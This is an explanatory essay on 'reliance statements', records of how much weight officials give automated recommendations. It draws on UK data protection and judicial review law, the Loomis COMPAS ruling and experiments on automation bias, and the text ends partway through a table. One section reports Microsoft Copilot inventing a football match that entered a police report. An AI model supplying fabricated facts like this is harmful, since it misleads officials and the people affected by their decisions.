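# Reliance statements in AI-assisted public decisions: recording how much weight an official gave to an automated recommendation

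## What a reliance statement is

Public bodies often use software to score, rank or classify applicants, and leave the decision to an official. A reliance statement is the official's record, for one such decision, of what the software recommended, what else the official considered, and how much the recommendation counted in the outcome. Councils, tax authorities and immigration departments already keep plenty of records about their software and their decisions, but even a complete set can omit how much the recommendation counted.

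### A refusal of emergency housing

In an invented case, a woman has been sleeping on a friend's sofa, and the friend asks her to leave. She fills in the council's online form for emergency housing and attaches a letter from her doctor about a heart condition. Software compares her answers, including those about her health, with the answers of past applicants and gives her 31 points out of 100. The council has set the software to label any score under 40 "low priority", so that label appears at the top of her case when a housing officer opens it the next morning. The officer has full authority to disagree with it. Seven minutes later, the officer selects "refuse" from a menu, types a one-line note ("Circumstances considered, threshold not met") and signs a template letter.

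The council tells the woman in its refusal letter that it has considered all the information she supplied and that her circumstances do not meet the threshold. Its file contains her form, the doctor's letter, the officer's note and a copy of the refusal. The score is stored in a different database and appears in neither the officer's note nor the refusal letter.

The officer could have reached the decision in quite different ways and left those same papers. Perhaps the officer read the form and the doctor's letter, decided to refuse, and only then looked at the label, which matched the decision. Perhaps the officer thought the case was finely balanced and refused because of the label. Or perhaps the officer saw "low priority", took the matter as settled and never opened the doctor's letter. The woman gets the same refusal each time, but in the last case nobody at the council weighed her medical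 evidence.

A reliance statement on the file would let a reader tell these mornings apart. In the finely balanced case, the officer might write that the software had rated the application low priority, that the doctor's letter supported a higher priority, and that without the rating the officer would probably have offered the applicant a room.

"Reliance statement" is a descriptive name that no statute or official guidance appears to use, though several writers have proposed similar ideas. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an official who uses AI must make reasonable inquiries into whether the system is suitable and reliable, and that the extent of those inquiries should depend partly on the "nature and degree of reliance" placed on it. Public Law Project, a British legal charity, had earlier proposed in *Securing meaningful transparency of public sector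 AI* (2024) that the explanation a public authority gives an applicant should include tailored information on what the tool contributed to the decision and which tasks it performed. In its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, tells organisations to keep a record of how the human was involved. A reliance statement has to cover both the software's part and the official's, because the weight of a recommendation depends on both.

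### Four records that people confuse with it

In a public register, a department publishes one description of a system for everybody. UK departments publish such entries under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, and Public Law Project wants a statutory duty to submit them. Canada has gone further than most countries in publishing this kind of document. A 2019 directive, described in *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), requires federal agencies that deploy automated decision systems to complete an impact assessment covering rights, fairness and accountability. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) examined the assessment and a peer review of the software that sorts applications for temporary resident visas. According to the assessment, officers keep their discretion and see neither the sorting rules nor the system's analysis. The peer reviewers focused on the modelling method, a decision tree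 they praised for its transparency, and said little about how officers decide. An applicant refused a visa could learn from these documents how the department meant its officers to work, but not what an officer thought of her file or whether its place in the sorted queue affected the attention it got.

A system log, the record of inputs, outputs and timestamps that software stores as it runs, is closer to the individual case. In the housing case, the log would show the score of 31, when the officer opened the application, and the choice of "refuse" seven minutes later. The interval is weak evidence of how closely the officer considered the application, because a practised officer can read a form and a doctor's letter in seven minutes, and a distracted one can leave both on the screen for an hour. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, treat logging as suited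 to the technical steps and call for separate documentation of what people do when they work with the system. They insist that organisations record what actually occurs, since daily practice tends to drift from the official workflow. A log does this for the software, but it records only the officer's clicks and not the reasoning behind them.

A statement of reasons is a public body's explanation of a decision to the person it affects. It is the record most easily mistaken for a reliance statement, because both concern why a particular case was decided as it was. But reasons justify an outcome, and an officer can write sound reasons for a refusal without mentioning what prompted it. Software can also write the reasons. *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), an essay from the Australian public law forum AUSPUBLAW, describes how predictive software can recommend the result that the most similar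 past cases received, and generative software can then produce reasons for that result. An overworked official could adopt both together, in which case a fluent letter full of case details would be poor evidence that anybody had thought about the case.

The remaining candidate is a notice that "AI was used". Australia will require a version of this from 10 December 2026, when organisations covered by its Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies certain programs that make or inform significant decisions. Holding Redlich's *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026) explains that the duty can extend to programs that are a key factor in a decision made by a person. Such notices fix a real problem. *AI & Human Rights* (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026) summarises a warning from the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that people may not know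 when AI influenced a decision about them, which makes the decision harder to challenge. Had the council printed "we use an automated tool to help assess applications" on its letter, the woman would at least have known what to ask about. But she could not have learned from that sentence how much weight the officer gave the tool's label, because it would have been true whether the officer ignored the label or read nothing else.

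### Solely automated and AI-assisted decisions

The difference between those two officers has legal consequences in the UK. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The article was added by the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Section 80* (2025). An AI-assisted decision is one that an official takes after seeing an automated output, or on a file that such an output has shaped. The term "AI-assisted" describes the process and the Act does not define it separately, so a decision that looks AI-assisted on paper can be solely automated in law.

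Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C has required a public body or company that takes a solely automated decision about someone to give them information about the decision and let them make representations about it, obtain human intervention, and contest it. This applies when the decision uses personal data and has a legal or similarly significant effect. Decisions about emergency housing clearly meet the effect condition, since the ICO lists refusal of housing support among its examples of a legal effect.

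What counts as meaningful is less certain. The ICO proposes that the human should review the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, have the authority to change the decision, understand the system's logic and limits, and take into account the relevant data. This applies to every decision, so spot checks are not enough, because they would leave some decisions unreviewed. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee's lateness and a manager gives the employee a warning. The manager's involvement was meaningful because the manager reviewed the attendance data before deciding. A companion page, *What is ADM?* (2026), gives the example of hospital software that sorts incoming patients by predicted urgency. If nobody meaningfully reviews the sorting, the triage is itself a solely automated decision. These criteria come from a draft on which the ICO consulted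 until 29 May 2026. A statutory code will follow, though it is not expected to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice*.

On these criteria, the officer who took "low priority" as settled and never opened the doctor's letter had the power to change the outcome but did not look at the relevant data. The refusal was therefore probably solely automated, which would entitle the woman to all four protections. The officer for whom the label tipped a balanced case did take a meaningful part, so that refusal was AI-assisted and the woman has no protection under Article 22C, even though the score decided the matter. Huq notes that the safeguards do not extend to decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influences the outcome.

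Her health makes the classification matter more. Under Article 22B, a public body may not take a solely automated significant decision based even partly on special category data, which includes health information, unless it meets one of two conditions. The first is that the decision rests entirely on data the person has explicitly agreed to have processed. The second is that there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Her file contains almost nothing about what the officer did in those seven minutes, though that may determine both whether the council could lawfully decide this way and which rights she has afterwards.

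There is a decent argument for drawing the line where Parliament did, because a person who really takes part in a decision already supplies much of what Article 22C exists to secure. If a council had to apply the full set of safeguards whenever a clerk glanced at a score, it might have little reason to employ the clerk. But this argument depends on the clerk paying attention, and people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output without checking it enough. Organisations also misjudge which side of the line they are on. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the regulator found many employers describing their recruitment tools as decision support, although the evidence suggested that there was often no meaningful human involvement in practice. Participants in an ICO roundtable, described in *Meaningful human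 involvement*, said a key challenge was demonstrating that the human's part was more than token.

Some existing law still applies to AI-assisted decisions. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by a law firm for London's councils, points to the general right to object under Article 21 of the UK GDPR, which applies when a public authority processes personal data for a public-interest task. Once someone objects, the authority must stop processing their data unless it can show compelling legitimate grounds or needs the data for legal claims, so somebody has to review the practice to see whether either exception applies. But that person may look only at the practice as a whole, and need not work out how much a score counted in the objector's own case. Equality law also applies, as does administrative law, which governs how public bodies use their powers.

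### The duty to give reasons and judicial review

According to *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a Justice of the UK Supreme Court, English law imposes no general duty on public bodies to give reasons for their decisions. However, a statute may impose one, courts will usually imply one where an official is acting rather like a judge, and fairness may demand one in particular circumstances. In the leading case, *Doody*, the House of Lords held that a Home Secretary who fixed the minimum term of a prison sentence had to show "how his mind is working". An explanation of that kind would be closer to a reliance statement than most official letters are.

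In judicial review, a court examines whether a public decision was lawful, whereas in an appeal on the merits a tribunal may substitute a better decision. As Sales explains, the court typically asks whether the official followed a fair procedure, stayed within the limits of the power, and reached a conclusion within the range open to a reasonable decision-maker. The official must also have considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant. An official to whom Parliament has given a discretion must exercise it. The official may take advice but may not let the adviser dictate the decision, and courts have held against a Home Secretary who merely rubber-stamped others' advice. Zerilli et al., in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, connect that rule to software, since an official who follows a tool uncritically may have given up the discretion in the same way.

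A judge reviewing the housing refusal would therefore ask whether the officer considered the doctor's letter and whether the officer or the software made the decision, not whether the woman deserved a room. In judicial review, witnesses seldom give oral evidence and courts do not ordinarily order the parties to disclose documents. Courts rely instead on the public body's duty of candour, which obliges it to explain the relevant facts fully. The council would have to explain what it knows, but its file contains only the officer's one-line note about how much weight the score was given.

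## What the record is for: appeals, courts and responsibility

Suppose the housing officer had filed the statement imagined earlier, admitting that the label tipped a balanced case. The woman would then know what to challenge. She could ask what the 31 points measured and whether the calculation took proper account of her heart condition, and she could send evidence on that point instead of resubmitting the whole application. If the officer had instead reported deciding to refuse before looking at the label, she might avoid spending time and money on challenging the software, since that would leave the refusal standing.

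An appeal panel that can reconsider the merits could also use the statement. Without it, the panel might treat an officer's refusal and a low score from the software as two independent assessments. If the statement shows that the officer simply followed the software, there was only one assessment, and nobody has weighed the medical evidence. The panel would then have good reason to consider the doctor's letter afresh.

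Appeal bodies sometimes use AI themselves. The AUSPUBLAW essay describes a plan in Nevada for a generative AI system to read the transcript and documents in an unemployment benefit appeal and recommend a ruling, which a human referee would then sign or revise. The state hoped to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. Experts warned that a court hearing a later challenge cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's, so a mistake that a hurried referee misses may be permanent. A record of what the referee checked would be unusually valuable there, because the court cannot redo the checking.

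Auditors can see over-reliance more easily because they read many files at once. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, expect it to develop gradually among a group of officials and to be more visible in data on decision patterns than in anything an official admits. They add that government often fails to collect such data in enough detail, or to publish it. A system log can show the share of decisions that match the recommendation, but a high share may only mean that the software is usually right. From reliance statements, the auditor would also learn whether officials say they reached those decisions for themselves. The legal scholar Adam Samaha, whom AUSPUBLAW quotes, has considered "thoughtfulness audits" for this purpose but doubts them because rubber-stamping is hard to define and verify, even random audits cost money, and the people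 who want them often lack the power to impose them. Having statements on file makes an audit cheaper, though somebody still has to check whether they are true.

The council might find that officers regularly give the label more weight than doctors' letters, and could then change the threshold of 40 or hide the label until the officer has read the file. If the woman went to court, the council's lawyers would have the officer's account from that morning instead of a recollection from months later, though a candid account can lose the case.

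### Did the official know enough?

Three of the legal questions a court might ask about the refusal depend heavily on how far the officer relied on the score. One concerns what the officer knew. It comes from *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside Metropolitan Borough Council*, a dispute about schools that the House of Lords decided in 1976.

As Huq recounts it, a newly elected council wanted to keep the grammar schools that its predecessor had agreed to replace. To do so, it had to select pupils before the new school year, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The Secretary of State doubted that the council could manage in time, judged its plan unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the old scheme. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had put the right question to himself and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right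 question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead at all, which is a harder test to meet than whether the selection would be satisfactory. The minister knew of the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a tolerable selection without them, so Lord Diplock concluded that the minister had not informed himself adequately.

Later courts have kept this duty within limits. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court said that the public body is mainly responsible for deciding what inquiries to make and how far to take them. The court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed, and the missing information must be so important that deciding without it was irrational. It is not enough for a claimant to show that a further inquiry would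 have been sensible or desirable. Lawyers call this deferential approach the *Wednesbury* standard, after a 1947 case. The court in *Balajigari* (2019) was slightly more demanding, saying that the wider an official's discretion, the more important it is that the official has the relevant information.

Huq argues from these cases that greater reliance on software calls for more inquiry into it. If an authority relies substantially on a recommendation, information about the system may become central to whether the decision was rational. The threshold for a court to intervene stays the same, but the authority has to find out more about the system to avoid intervention. Paul Craig, whose textbook *Administrative Law* Huq discusses, would go further. He thinks the duty to inquire should be more demanding where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and questions whether *Wednesbury* review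 is strong enough. He suggests that courts apply closer scrutiny where AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk.

The two views would differ if the council had read the supplier's own test results but commissioned no test on local applicants. On Huq's approach, the woman must show that no reasonable council could have been satisfied with those results. A court that followed Craig could examine for itself whether they were good enough for decisions about who gets shelter. Huq's approach is easier for judges to apply because it needs no new doctrine, but it gives the council the benefit of the doubt in just the cases where applicants know least about the software.

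On either view, the court has to know how much the officer relied on the score before it can decide how much the council should have known about the model. An officer who refused before seeing the label needed to know almost nothing about the model. If the label decided a close case, somebody at the council should have known whether the model handles medical conditions sensibly. The officer cannot find that out in seven minutes, so the council has to check beforehand and tell the officer the result. Cordingley (2026), in *AI in local decision-making*, warns that an authority that cannot explain the origin, relevance or quality of its key inputs may struggle to show that it was properly informed. If the officer never opened the doctor's letter, the failure to inquire has little to do with software, because the missing information was in the file.

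### Whose decision was it?

An official can break the rule against surrendering a discretion by fettering it (treating a rule or policy as binding when the law requires an open mind) or by delegating it improperly (letting somebody else decide without authority to do so). Uncritical reliance on software could be either. Zerilli et al. treat it as fettering when officials bind themselves to an in-house algorithm, and as improper delegation to the developer when they defer to an outside company's product.

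Both faults appeared in *Lavender*, a planning case from 1970 that Kazim and Tomlinson cite. The housing minister refused permission to dig gravel from farmland, and his decision letter said his policy was to refuse if the Minister of Agriculture objected. The court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had in effect let his colleague decide. The claimant could prove this because the letter gave the real reason, but few officials will write that they refuse everyone with an automated score under 40.

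Without such a letter, the evidence is hard to assemble. Cordingley notes that the law allows policies and tools so long as the discretion stays real and the official genuinely considers exceptions. Calling a tool "advisory" will rarely be enough for a council, though, because what counts is how officers work in practice. In the easy kind of case Kazim and Tomlinson describe, the official has visibly ignored something relevant, and the affected person can argue that point without proving why it happened. In the difficult kind, the claim is that officials as a group have come to depend on a tool, perhaps because everybody it flags as high risk gets an adverse decision. The court may then have to work through technical evidence that the claimant cannot easily obtain.

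A reliance statement can make a difficult case easy. If the officer's statement listed the documents the officer had read and did not include the doctor's letter, the woman could argue, without needing to raise automation bias, that the officer overlooked relevant evidence.

In the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*, which AUSPUBLAW discusses, a statute required a minister to consider representations about a sacred site, and he relied on a summary of them. The judges accepted that staff could help him establish what people had argued, but he had to understand and evaluate the arguments himself. Justice Kiefel reasoned that a minister who reads only a summary is considering somebody else's view of the representations. Software that condenses a file for a busy official raises a similar concern. According to the AUSPUBLAW essay, nobody could sensibly expect a minister to read all 700 pages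 submitted in a later case, but the core arguments need the minister's own attention. American law has no equivalent of the rule against fettering, and courts there instead examine whether the agency can explain its decision.

An official in England can therefore rely heavily on software and still act lawfully. An officer who reads everything, finds the case balanced and lets the software's label decide it has kept an open mind, unlike one who treats the label as settled. A reliance statement that gave only the label's weight, such as "decisive", would fit both officers, so it must also include what else the official looked at.

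### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

If nobody opened the doctor's letter, the council's claim to have considered all the woman's information was false, and she would have had no way to know. Besides being untrue, a false reason also does harm by hiding the facts that would show that an official failed to inquire or surrendered their discretion. Cordingley sees a milder form of this danger in honest attempts at plain English, which can misdescribe the system's role.

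A council takes a risk if it waits for a lawsuit before recording how much weight an official gave to an automated recommendation. In *Ermakov*, a homelessness case from 1995, the Court of Appeal refused to let a council replace the reasons in its decision letter with different ones that an officer supplied after the claim had begun. An official facing a lawsuit has a motive to remember the reasoning in its most defensible form, and may do so sincerely.

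### The risk score in *Loomis*

That problem arose in the best-known American ruling on a risk score, where the court had to decide how much a judge could rely on the score. The case concerned sentencing and the constitutional right to due process, so English courts would not follow it directly in administrative law.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a shooting, which he denied. They dropped the charges related to the shooting, but the plea terms let the judge consider them at sentencing. Loomis's pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates the risk of reoffending by comparing a defendant with groups of past offenders. He scored high on all three scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to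 determine the severity of a sentence or whether a defendant went to prison. The judge nevertheless told Loomis that he had been identified through COMPAS as a high risk to the community. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, and the risk tools. The two sentences came to six years in prison and five under supervision.

When Loomis challenged the sentence, the same judge explained that he had used COMPAS only to corroborate his own findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence. *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Bradley, 2016) allows judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to decide whether somebody goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. A score also may not be the determinative factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community.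 The judge must explain the other factors that independently support the sentence. Every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings: the company keeps its method secret, the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, some studies suggest that the tool may disproportionately class minority offenders as high risk, and nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.

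Two other justices in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* wanted to tighten this. Chief Justice Roggensack thought the main opinion used "consider" and "rely" as if they meant the same thing. She defined relying as depending on something, and concluded that a judge may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. On that reading, the degree of reliance is the only legal test. Justice Abrahamson would have required judges to evaluate the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record, partly so that appeal courts could review the decision meaningfully. She admitted that her own court had not understood COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers, and the court had turned down the company's offer to file a brief.

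Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, doubts that the ruling changed much. A score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, so there is no reason to give it to judges who may use it only to confirm sentences they would have reached anyway. The court also gave judges conflicting guidance by praising risk tools for supplying better information while warning that they may be wrong and biased. People who defer to software often do not notice, so a judge may sincerely but wrongly report having decided independently.

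The first of these points goes slightly too far, because the court left the score some uses, such as identifying low-risk offenders who could avoid prison and setting the conditions of supervision. The warnings may also help, since Zerilli et al. found early evidence from simulated trials that telling judges about a tool's low accuracy reduces some of their deference to it. But Green's argument fits what happened to Loomis. The judge named the score among his reasons for refusing probation, and the Supreme Court accepted that it was not determinative because he had named other reasons too. Almost any sentencing judge can point to the offence and the defendant's record. Such independent factors show that the sentence has support without the score, but the judge might still have chosen a different sentence without it.

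Roggensack recalled an older Wisconsin rule that judges must explain how the factors they considered affected the sentence. If courts applied that rule strictly to COMPAS, judges would have to give something close to a reliance statement. She thought the judge had mentioned the score only in passing, although he had told Loomis directly what it showed. The only direct evidence of what the judge would have done without the score was his own account, given after the challenge had begun. A statement at sentencing would have been better evidence, though it would still have depended on how well he understood his own reasoning.

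### A football match that never took place

The problem in the West Midlands was that hardly anybody knew software had been involved. In October 2025 a safety advisory group convened by Birmingham City Council decided that supporters of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club, should not attend a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. West Midlands Police had pressed for the ban. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the deciding factor for the force was its assessment of disorder in Amsterdam when the club played Ajax a year earlier.

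The group made its decision on 16 October. After heavy public criticism it agreed to reconsider, and on 24 October the force gave it a written report. One line described a match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United in November 2023 that never took place. On 1 December the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the Home Affairs Committee that the reference came from "social media scraping", not an AI search. On 6 January he told the MPs that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from Google. A few days later he wrote to correct himself, saying the source was Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The committee accepted that he had not meant to mislead it, since nobody had told him. But officers elsewhere in the force knew by then, and the MPs criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

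The West Ham match first appeared eight days after the decision, so its timing does not support the suggestion in The Independent's headline, *Police chief blames AI for banning Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*, that Copilot caused the ban. But the Home Affairs Committee found that AI had also supplied some of the questionable information in a letter that the force sent to the group's chair on 10 October, before the decision. The letter described people being thrown into the river in Amsterdam, whereas Dutch police told inspectors that the one person thrown into the water was a Maccabi supporter. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, reasoned that such inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban, and concluded that confirmation bias had influenced them. Nobody can now establish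 how much the AI-generated material affected the decision.

If the force had recorded on 10 October where each claim came from, who had checked it and how much it mattered to the recommendation, an intelligence officer could have seen which claims rested on Copilot alone. The group's chair, who had asked for information robust enough for the weight it might have to bear, could have asked for better information. Guildford could have answered the MPs from the file on 1 December. The record would have been useful even if it had shown only that Copilot made no difference.

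The force kept ordinary records no better. One officer made handwritten notes of the key conversation with Dutch police, turned them into an email and disposed of the notes. Cooke also found that the force wrote up several important matters long after the event. The video of the 16 October meeting shows the group weighing a range of risks, including the likelihood of protest, but a commander later told officers that the decision was specifically about the travelling fans' behaviour. The video let Cooke compare the reasons the force gave with the ones it had acted on, and he attributed the difference to carelessness.

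A reliance statement might still have missed Copilot, because Copilot made no recommendation and a form that asked only about scores and recommendations would not have covered it. Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban* reports that, according to the MP who opened the debate, the force was considering AI but had not yet authorised it. Staff who use an unauthorised tool are unlikely to volunteer the fact, and in October they could simply leave it out. A form that asked for the source of every important claim would at least have forced them to admit using Copilot or write something false.

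### Blame, false comfort and careful wording

In August 2026 the police watchdog for England and Wales, the IOPC, announced an investigation into Guildford, who had by then left the force, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The allegations may not lead to disciplinary proceedings, but they could reasonably make an official hesitate to sign a statement about relying on software.

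Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for this danger. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and the institution behind it. Green, who draws on her work, gives the example of Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false match by facial recognition software. The companies behind the system blamed the operators, the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

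A statement signed by the official alone does invite this. If the woman's file contains one line in which the officer admits following the label, the officer looks careless, even though other people set the threshold at 40, put the label at the top of the screen and decided how many applications an officer must clear in a morning. The council should therefore keep its own record, alongside the statement, of the officer's caseload that day, training and any targets, and of what the council knew about the software's errors. A reader could then judge whether a conscientious officer could have done better. This largely answers the objection, and officials can still be held partly responsible. Zerilli et al. report that people seem to use algorithms more critically when they expect to account for their decisions.

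Green's main criticism is harder to answer. He examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. He argues that the evidence, on the whole, shows people cannot reliably do what any of these policies expects of them, and that the policies do harm by reassuring the public about tools that nobody has fixed. Austria's employment service, for example, promoted its algorithm as objective and precise, but described it as a mere "second opinion" for staff when critics objected. A reliance statement could likewise make a bad tool look supervised.

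The best reply to Green's objection is that the statement records what happened under the oversight and does not promise that the oversight worked. If several hundred statements showed officers following the label without reading the medical evidence, that would be a strong argument for withdrawing the tool, though somebody would have to read the statements and have the power to withdraw it. Green's objection would succeed if a council treated signed statements as a sufficient reason to keep its software. Green wants an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and to obtain public review and approval. An agency's record of its own choices would help if it contained that evidence. Caseload and training records would not provide it, because an officer with plenty of time and a training certificate may still be unable to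 tell when a score is wrong.

Officials quickly learn what wording courts like, and "the score was one factor among many" is easy to type into every file. The *Loomis* rules encourage this, because a judge who may consider a score but not rely on it has every reason to write "considered". English law gives less cause for evasion, since an officer who has read the file with an open mind may admit that the recommendation tipped the balance. Asking for particulars also helps, such as which documents the officer opened and what the decision would have been without the score, because a stock phrase does not answer those questions and a reviewer can check the answers against other evidence.

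The agency's own record is the weakest answer to this objection, though the agency's targets may explain how officers word their statements. If managers count every departure from the recommendation as an error, officers will tend to follow it and then write that they reached the same view independently. An auditor who saw the target alongside the statements would know to distrust them, but still wouldn't know what any one officer had thought.

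## How often officials defer to automated recommendations

A council cannot use a single figure to predict how often its officers will follow a label like "low priority" when it is wrong. In one hiring experiment, people accepted nearly everything the software suggested, while in another, experienced professionals paid it little attention even though they would have earned more by following it. Studies of judges and social workers at work mostly find that recommendations have a modest influence. They also find that some officials ignore good recommendations or accept only the ones that suit them, so a reliance statement has to be able to record those habits as well as deference.

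### Following too much, too little or selectively

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, an official acts on a wrong output, as when the housing officer refuses the woman because of the label, although the doctor's letter in the same file is evidence against it. In an error of omission, the official misses something because the software did not flag it. For example, if the council's software also flagged applications that mention a serious illness but missed hers, an officer might wrongly assume that she was healthy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on the risks of advanced AI, notes that studies of aviation and monitoring tasks have found both errors with older kinds of automation. There is newer evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis.

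Experiments on officials have mostly studied errors of commission, which are easier to stage. Researchers show people a wrong recommendation and count how many follow it. Errors of omission, in which an official takes the lack of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong, may be harder to record because the official has no recommendation to write down.

The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, which *Computer Says No* (2021) describes as not using an algorithm even when it would be beneficial. A housing officer who overlooks a correct "high priority" label because they distrust all scores harms an applicant, just as an officer who trusts every score does. Officials may also show selective adherence, following advice when it fits what they already believe, often about a particular group. An officer who suspects that single people staying on friends' sofas are seldom really homeless might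 accept "low priority" for them without question, but check more carefully when the same label appears on a family's application. That officer could have a reasonable-looking number of overrides (decisions that depart from the recommendation), even though all of them favour families.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured both over-reliance and aversion in an experiment comparing cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public. Members of the public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials and cadets in 3.9%. These percentages include trials where the advice was right, so the chance of following advice that was actually wrong must have been higher. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The cadets' training and experience seem to have protected them against bad advice without making them more likely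 to accept good advice.

### Experiments with officials and professionals

The best-known experiments in public administration are three that Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran in the Netherlands and published in 2023. Participants made a decision about a teacher after seeing a prediction that the teacher would perform well or badly, and other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. In the first study, 605 participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second study, with 904 participants, had the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

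Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. They again found no automation bias, but they found no selective adherence either. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, had broken shortly before, and they suggest that it had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but a single study conducted after the scandal cannot separate its effect from other differences between civil servants and the earlier participants. Their test for automation bias also only compared deference to an algorithm with deference to a human expert, so it would have missed people who deferred far too much to both.

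Dutch police officers behaved more like the participants in the second study. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave officers a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system, varying whether its recommendation matched the officers' professional intuition and whether it came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their intuition, and the explanations made no difference to their trust. This tendency helps when the software is wrong and the officer's instinct is sound, but it also makes fair software less likely to correct a biased officer. It makes reliance statements harder to interpret too, because an officer who says the recommendation merely confirmed an existing view may be telling the truth and may still have stopped checking sooner because of it.

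The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran a larger experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). First, 528 members of the public did timed sums and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used the results to train software to predict who would perform or repay well. The professionals then chose whom to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs of these people, and their pay depended on how one of the people they chose had done.

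About 460 of the professionals chose without the software. Another 474 had a "fair" version that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had a "generic" version that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told the last group that relying on the generic version might lead them to discriminate. The warning seems to have made little difference, since professionals followed both versions to the same limited extent. Even when the software graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the software.

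Yet this weak influence changed whom the professionals chose. Without software, they favoured women. With the fair version that preference disappeared, and with the generic version they discriminated against women and against Italians. A professional in the generic group could have truthfully written that the software counted for little in each of the 12 choices. The discrimination would have been visible only when many people's choices were combined. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission unit that summarised the study, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination, and the results support that conclusion.

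Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals overrode the fair software to favour the kinds of applicant they preferred. But their own analysis shows that personal preferences affected choices about as much when there was no software. The professionals kept their biases, which is different from using them to decide when to believe the software, so these results are weaker evidence of selective adherence.

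HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a hiring experiment with very different results. People chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one, but when the AI was severely biased, they picked its preferred candidates roughly 90% of the time. The results probably differed because the candidates in this experiment were equally qualified, so the résumés gave people no grounds to disagree with the recommendation. The Joint Research Centre's professionals could see differences in education, income and interview score, and had already stated what they were looking for. An officer with a finely balanced housing application is closer to the hiring experiment's participants, which suggests that officials will defer most when they have the least other information.

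### Judges and social workers on the job

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, comes closer than experiments with invented cases to showing what officials do when somebody's liberty or safety depends on their decision. When the police arrest someone there, a judge decides whether to release the person on a written promise to return to court (a signature bond) or require a cash deposit (cash bail). Software called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. In the trial, reported in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) calculated a recommendation in every case but showed it to the judge only in randomly selected cases.

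| Recommendation and decision | Judge did not see the recommendation (943 cases) | Judge saw the recommendation (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
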